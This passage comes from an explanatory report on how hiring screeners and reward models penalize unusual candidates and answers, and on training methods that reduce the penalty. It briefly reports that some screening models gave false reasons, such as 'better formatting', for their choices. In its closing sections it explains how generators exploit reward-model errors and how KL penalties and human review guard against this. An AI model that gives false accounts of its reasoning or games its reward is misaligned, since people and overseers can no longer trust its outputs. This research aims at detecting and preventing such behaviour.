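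Evaluating a random sample of the rejected applicants narrows this range. If 20 of 50 prove qualified, the employer can estimate that 58 of the 145 were, which gives a rate of 42 / (42 + 58) = 42%. Sampling error leaves a range of about 36% to 50%. The evaluators must still judge unusual applicants fairly, or the check will repeat the original mistake.

Inspecting a system's design can sometimes rule out one cause of a penalty without any data on outcomes. The recruitment system in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* extracts job titles but no employer or university names, so its matching step cannot penalize an unfamiliar university. An unfamiliar job title might still cause a poor match.

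Dividing applicants into tenths puts enough people in each level, but it groups moderately unusual people with extreme outliers. A narrower level, such as the least typical 1%, would contain only ten of the audit's 1,000 applicants, so its results would be uncertain. Under Accessibility Standards Canada's precautionary rule, organizations may not use an inability to quantify the risk as a reason to delay protective measures where serious or irreversible harm is possible.

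Changing the reference group can change who counts as an outlier. A former army logistics officer may be unusual among a company's accountants but typical of the people in a language model's training text. An auditor should choose the reference group before seeing the scores and repeat the analysis with at least one other. If people who are unusual among current employees are penalized but people who are unusual among all applicants are not, the auditor has found a penalty for differing from existing staff, not for rarity in general.

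### Constructed résumés with a known ranking

Auditors can avoid several of these problems by inventing the candidates. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications for each job. They then created weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred ones. Auditors therefore know which candidate in each pair is better, even if the screener rejects both.

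The study's main measure, criterion validity, is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate. When candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% of pairs with résumés written by Claude and 93% of those written by Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% and 50%, but 94% of its errors across all the unequal pairs were refusals to choose, not choices of the weaker candidate. For equal pairs, the right response was to choose neither. Some models chose anyway and gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

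These tests do not measure typicality, because the equal pairs differ in signals of race and gender. The same method could measure it by giving one candidate's résumé an unusual form:

penalty gap = P(better candidate chosen | better one has the usual form) − P(better candidate chosen | better one has the unusual form)

In both cases, the weaker candidate's résumé has the other form. If a model chose correctly 90% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second, the gap would be 12 percentage points. Unlike the presentation flip rate, this gap shows which form the model favors. An auditor could also create hundreds of such pairs to make up for the scarcity of outliers.

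Ordinary instability could still resemble a penalty. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four retrieval models with

exclusion = résumés that fall out of the top n after an edit / résumés originally in the top n

Changing the gender or race suggested by a name pushed 46% of résumés out of the top five on average. But the models were sometimes about as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics, such as adding typos or replacing line breaks with spaces. A test for an atypicality penalty therefore needs a control edit that leaves the résumé as typical as it was before.

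Constructed résumés are much less useful for testing how a system treats unusual qualifications than how it treats unusual form. Castleman and colleagues' rule cannot rank a licensed accountant with six years of experience against an unlicensed one who designed the company's accounting software, because each has a qualification the other lacks. Many outliers are unusual in this way, so someone still has to decide what their experience is worth.

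The résumés may also be too typical. Language models wrote them, so even the supposedly unusual ones could have predictable wording. When Castleman and colleagues used real résumés from Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of nine points. Yu and colleagues wrote theirs using fixed rules, which they acknowledge may miss complex careers and individual writing styles.

Yu and colleagues also point out that nobody can directly observe how unfair a real screener is, which makes it hard to check an audit's accuracy. They suggest building screeners with a known bias to see whether the audit detects it. To test an audit of typicality penalties, researchers could deduct five points from the score of every résumé in an unusual form and check whether the estimated penalty grows by five points.

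## How to train systems that treat outliers fairly

Once an audit finds an atypicality penalty, developers can change the model's training loss, correct its scores, or change how a generator learns from those scores.

### Training on the worst-served cases

Most models learn by minimizing their average loss, a measure of how wrong their predictions are. Because unusual examples are few, they carry little weight in the average. Suppose 10 of 100 training examples are unusual. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on each usual example and 2.0 on each unusual one, for an average of 0.38. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on every example. Ordinary training would therefore select A, although its loss on the unusual examples is four times B's.

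Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the loss under an unfavorable reweighting of the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used it to protect minority groups without knowing who belonged to them. Their objective is

worst-case loss = max over Q near P of the average loss under Q

P gives every training example equal weight, while Q may give some examples more. If Q doubles the total weight of the unusual examples to 20%, A's loss rises to 0.56 and B's stays at 0.5, so B wins. How far Q may move from P depends on m, the share of the data that belongs to the smallest group developers want to protect. The limit on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from P, is

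r = (1/m − 1)²

The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the average loss of any group that large, so lowering it reduces the maximum possible average loss for every such group, without anyone having to identify the groups.

In practice, developers can choose a threshold η and minimize the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

Training then ignores examples with losses below η and squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds η. With η = 0.4, this gives 0.1 × 1.6² = 0.256 for model A and 0.1² = 0.01 for model B.

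Hashimoto and colleagues tried DRO on an autocomplete keyboard trained on tweets in African American Language (AAL) and standard English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets with the keyboard, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. With AAL as the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction for AAL tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The crowdworkers copied tweets assigned to them, so the experiment did not test how AAL speakers would rate the keyboard when writing their own messages.

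DRO reduces large errors in either direction, so in hiring, a weak unusual applicant whose score is too high counts as much as a strong one whose score is too low. Reweighting also can't help a model identify qualified unusual applicants if it lacks the information to tell them apart from unqualified ones. Hashimoto and his coauthors consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions, partly because the examples with high losses may not match the groups known to face discrimination.

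### Mislabeled examples and genuine outliers

Now suppose the ten difficult examples are ordinary ones with wrong labels. Model A predicts the correct labels, so it has a high loss on all ten. Model B has partly learned the wrong labels. The losses are the same as before, so DRO again selects B, this time wrongly. The loss alone doesn't show whether the model misjudged a person or someone mislabeled them.

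When m = 10%, the formula for r gives 81, so Q can put all its weight on just over 1% of the examples. A few wrong labels could then dominate training.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A model can learn to rely on the background and then fail on the exceptions. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.3% on average but 62.6% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Group DRO, which gives more weight to known groups with high losses, raised the worst group's accuracy to 90.6% and lowered the average to 92.7%.

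The researchers then flipped some of the training labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Group DRO and for their own method, POTER.

| Labels flipped | Group DRO | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% |

POTER weights each training picture by how closely it resembles a small set of correctly labeled pictures from the minority groups, rather than by its loss. A landbird over land mislabeled "waterbird" looks unlike the reference pictures of waterbirds over land, so it gets little weight.

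This works because the developers already know what a genuine exception looks like. An outlier unlike any picture in the reference set would get little weight, as a mislabeled picture does. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that groups missing from the reference set remain an open problem. Many outliers also belong to no group. Group DRO has a similar limit. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it needs a group label for every training and validation example, and a low training loss for a minority group does not guarantee accuracy on new members of that group.

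A simpler defense is to discard the examples with the highest losses. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DORO, a 2021 method that does this. But if 1,000 training examples include 30 with wrong labels and 20 genuine outliers, and these 50 have the highest losses, discarding the top 5% removes the outliers along with the mislabeled examples.

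Hashimoto and his coauthors left open whether any algorithm could be fair to unknown groups and also resist bad data. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. Its algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case result even when labels are arbitrarily wrong. The proof covers only a single artificial neuron and groups known in advance, so it doesn't yet help with outliers in a large model.

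### Subtracting typicality from a score

Developers can also leave a trained model alone and correct its output. For a typicality weight α, the correction is

corrected score = score − (estimated α) × log-likelihood

The estimate of α has to come from items of equal quality. Suppose the true α is 0.2, but predictable answers also tend to be better, with quality rising by 0.3 points per unit of log-likelihood. A regression that leaves out quality gives a slope of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 points per unit removes the unfair 0.2 along with 0.3 points of real quality. If two answers are equally good and their log-likelihoods differ by 2, the unusual one now scores 0.6 points higher. A garbled answer 10 units lower gets a 3-point bonus. A perplexity correction for search models went wrong in a similar way, turning one retriever's preference for machine text into a larger preference for human text.

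Matched pairs avoid this mistake, but if the raters favor typical answers too, part of the penalty will remain.

*One Bias After Another* removes a bias inside the reward model, before it calculates the score. The researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They average the model's internal vectors for each kind of text and take the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as the direction p that represents the feature. For a new response with vector h, they calculate

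h′ = h − s(p · h)p

where s is the strength of the correction. With h = (3, 4), p = (1, 0) and s = 1, h′ is (0, 4). The model then calculates the reward from h′, so anything it had encoded along p no longer counts.

Before the correction, adding a phrase of doubt to the correct answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The correction reduced this loss in every model and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. Similar corrections for answer length and position lowered that average to 69.3%.

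Removing too much also destroyed useful information. Another test attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence on questions it could answer correctly. The removed direction contained mostly bias in Skywork-Qwen-8B, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at s = 1, then fell to 0.01 at s = 1.5. The same direction contained mostly knowledge in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at s = 1.

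The method is least promising for the preference for familiar model styles, which is the bias closest to an atypicality penalty. The researchers class this bias as resistant to such correction because style is hard to separate from content and its effect depends on the prompt. A single direction is unlikely to represent familiar style in both a poem and a computer program.

### Evening out rewards

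Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, avoid having to name each bias. They treat reward as a resource, like network bandwidth, that a reward model distributes among training examples. For each pair of responses, they calculate the margin a, which is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. They then measure how evenly n margins are distributed, for example with Jain's index:

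J = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (n × (a₁² + … + aₙ²))

J is 1 when all margins are equal. The reward model trains on the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a bonus for evenness.

This could reduce an atypicality penalty, although the study did not test for one. Suppose that in each of two pairs, the better response leads by 2 points of quality and the more typical response gets an extra point. If the better response is the typical one in the first pair and the unusual one in the second, the margins are 3 and 1 and J is 0.8. Without the extra point, both margins would be 2 and J would be 1. But when the quality gap is large in one pair and small in another, the margins should differ, so evenness is the wrong goal.

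The new reward models were about as accurate as the standard one. On RewardBench, the standard model scored 78.1%, the version that adds the evenness bonus scored 78.4%, and a version that multiplies the loss by a measure of evenness scored 77.5%. This last version lost almost four points on difficult chat questions. Both new models showed a smaller gap in reward between more and less stereotypical sentences.

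The researchers also applied the idea to generators trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a Llama 3 model, the evenness bonus raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.7% to 20.5%, but increasing the bonus too far lowered performance. These results show that more even rewards can improve a generator. However, "fairness" here means similar treatment of different kinds of data, such as requests for help and tests of harmlessness, rather than fair treatment of unusual answers.

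In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited reward models across nine attributes of people, including age, gender and ethnicity. They compared how well each model agreed with different groups' preferences and tested whether it favored responses associated with some groups. They found significant gaps and proposed what they describe as the first method to reduce them in reward modeling. This kind of method depends on knowing which group a preference or response comes from. It could help a group that is rare among the people who label preference data, but not someone whose preferences are unusual within every group.

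### Generators that keep rare good answers

A generator should still be able to produce good answers that are rare. Verbalized sampling does this by changing the prompt, while the methods below change the model.

In most preference data, the preferred answer is the more typical one. DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, reverses this when it builds preference pairs. The model writes many responses to each prompt, and a reward model sorts them by quality. DivPO then takes the rarest good response as the preferred one and the most common poor response as the rejected one. For example, if five good jokes about coffee involve a mugging and one involves a nervous bean, DivPO takes the bean joke as the preferred response.

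*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares DivPO with MoDA, a method based on reinforcement learning. During training, MoDA gives the model the same prompt under six numbered roles, with instructions as plain as "You are role 3". Each response i earns

reward = quality reward + w × gate × distance to the most similar other response + penalties

The gate is 1 if the response meets a quality threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor response gets no reward for being different. The threshold depends on how well the original model answers the same prompt. The penalties discourage responses that are too long, switch languages or mention the role. After training, users can request answers under different roles or omit the role to get a single standard answer.

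The table gives results for the Qwen3-8B model. Diversity is the average distance between answers across four tasks, and accuracy is the average on seven standard tests. The last column gives the quality of answers on NoveltyBench, a test that uses prompts with many good answers.

| Version | Diversity | Accuracy | NoveltyBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 0.164 | 62.9% | 4.58 |
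| DivPO, no reasoning | 0.271 | 66.2% | 4.87 |
| MoDA, no reasoning | 0.419 | 73.2% | 5.47 |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.174 | 75.8% | 4.90 |
| DivPO, with reasoning | 0.218 | 71.7% | 5.06 |
| MoDA, with reasoning | 0.695 | 76.8% | 3.39 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, both methods improved all three measures. With reasoning, DivPO lost about four points of accuracy, while MoDA gained far more diversity but produced worse answers on NoveltyBench. MoDA's accuracy figures come from single answers without a role, so they don't reflect that drop in quality. Without reasoning, most of MoDA's 10-point accuracy gain came from two of the seven tests. The diversity measure favors MoDA, which trained on a similar one.

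MoDA's gate also depends on a reward model, a version of Skywork-Llama-8B. If that model underrates a good but unusual response, the response may fail the gate and miss the reward that MoDA gives for being different.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to prevent the narrowing that occurs during supervised fine-tuning. They separate what a response is about from how the model writes it:

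P(y | x) = sum over z of R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and z is a short plan, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad". R gives the probability of each plan, and Q gives the probability of each response that could follow it. Fine-tuning should improve Q, but it usually also narrows R, because the example answers cover fewer subjects than the pretraining text.

The researchers put such annotations before each passage of the pretraining text, so the model learns a wide range of plans. During fine-tuning, the model sees a plan before each example answer but is not trained to predict the plan. When someone asks for a story, the model writes a plan, then follows it.

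For stories by a model with 2.5 billion parameters, diversity fell from 8.56 to 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning but only to 8.30 after fine-tuning with annotations, which avoids about 85% of the loss. The score is the average entropy of features such as location and genre, so it rises when these vary more between stories. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without. This method is meant to keep rare subjects as common as they were before tuning, whereas DivPO gives them a bonus.

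The method requires another language model to annotate the pretraining text. Adding annotations only during fine-tuning recovered much less diversity. Springer and colleagues did not test preference tuning, which could make the plans less diverse again.

If good answers are available in advance, developers can also train on several for each prompt. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used varied answers written by several models and added random noise to part of the input. The model learned to use the noise as a cue for choosing among the answers. On short stories by Qwen2.5-7B, diversity was 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, and quality was 51.0, compared with 43.7. The most diverse rival method reached 42.3 for diversity but only 44.6 for quality. Across two models and two writing tests, PRISM always had the highest quality, usually with slightly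 less diversity than the most diverse rival.

### The case for keeping some penalty

A reward model learns little about kinds of text that rarely appear in its training data, so it scores them less accurately. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models can become more accurate on data like their training set while getting worse on new prompts and on responses from other language models.

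Such errors do limited harm when a reward model scores a random sample, because some scores are too high and others too low. But a generator in training moves toward the highest scores. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar answers, all equally good. The errors in their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar answers and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the best-scoring familiar answer gets about 1.6 extra points and the best-scoring unfamiliar one about 6.5. The generator will almost certainly learn to produce an unfamiliar answer, even though it is no better than the familiar ones.

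*Forty Shades of Blue* shows the danger of rewarding diversity without checking quality. A model trained on the diversity reward alone gave more varied answers than any other version, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered under different roles, because the easiest way to vary its answers was to get them wrong.

The exploration bonus in hiring adds points for uncertainty, and an employer who interviews an unfamiliar applicant learns about that person and can correct the estimate. But a generator that produces an overrated answer gets the same mistaken reward every time unless someone checks the answer. If nobody does, subtracting points for uncertainty is safer than adding them.

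The usual safeguard is the KL term in preference tuning. Each response y to a prompt x incurs a charge of

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With β = 0.1, raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten incurs a penalty of 1.15 points, compared with 0.23 points when starting from one in a hundred. The rarer response therefore needs a reward 0.92 points higher to become equally common. This difference penalizes atypicality if the two responses are equally good, but it also prevents a small error in the reward from making an extremely unlikely response dominate. The penalty applies to increases in probability, so a rare response can keep its original probability without being penalized.

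Limiting extreme rewards is less harmful to outliers. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not keep individual rewards near zero. Hong and colleagues add a penalty when the rewards in a training batch do not sum to zero, which discourages extreme values. A good unusual answer can still earn a normal reward, but the penalty limits how much an answer can earn by exploiting an error. Reward models trained this way scored more than 5% higher on difficult preference tests. A generator trained with one of them wrote 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

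### Telling a valuable outlier from an exploited error

An excellent unusual answer and an answer that exploits the reward model can have the same high score and the same low probability, so a system needs other evidence to distinguish them. It can run tests on a program or check each step of a mathematical proof. It can then reward any solution that passes, with no penalty for unfamiliarity.

An essay or a joke has no such test, but a second reward model may help if it has a different base model and different training data, because it is then less likely to make the same errors. Agreement between the two is still weak evidence, because reward models can share biases. All five reward models in *One Bias After Another* tended to prefer a wrong answer stated directly to one expressed with doubt.

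Another check is to rewrite the answer in ordinary wording and formatting, keep its content, and score it again. If an answer earned a high reward only because it had three spaces between its words, the reward will drop. If a novel argument keeps its high reward, the wording probably did not cause it. An answer that scores low in its original form and high after the rewrite may have been penalized for its atypical style. The check can't show whether an argument is sound, and rewriting may spoil a poem whose value lies in its wording.

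Song's survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes some training methods that discard responses when the reward model is uncertain about them. This removes valuable outliers along with the errors. A system could instead send uncertain responses with high rewards to human reviewers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses meet both conditions, and that 30 of these are valuable while 70 exploit errors in the reward model. Reviewers who judge each case correctly 80% of the time would keep 24 of the 30 valuable responses and let through 14 of the 70 exploits. They would need to review only 100 responses instead of all 10,000.

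But reviewers may also prefer familiar answers. If they recognized only half of the valuable responses, they would keep 15 instead of 24. Song notes that people often disagree about complex reasoning and code, which limits what a reward model can learn from their judgments. Reviewers would do better with test results, time to follow an unfamiliar argument, and a version of the response in ordinary wording to read beside the original.

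Review can also help with the mislabeled examples in DRO. Developers could ask people to check the labels of the training examples with the highest losses, correct the wrong ones and keep the genuine outliers, instead of discarding all of these examples. In both settings, every reviewed example gives the model reliable evidence about a kind of input it has rarely seen. As the model's errors on such inputs shrink, developers can reduce the penalty that guards against those errors.
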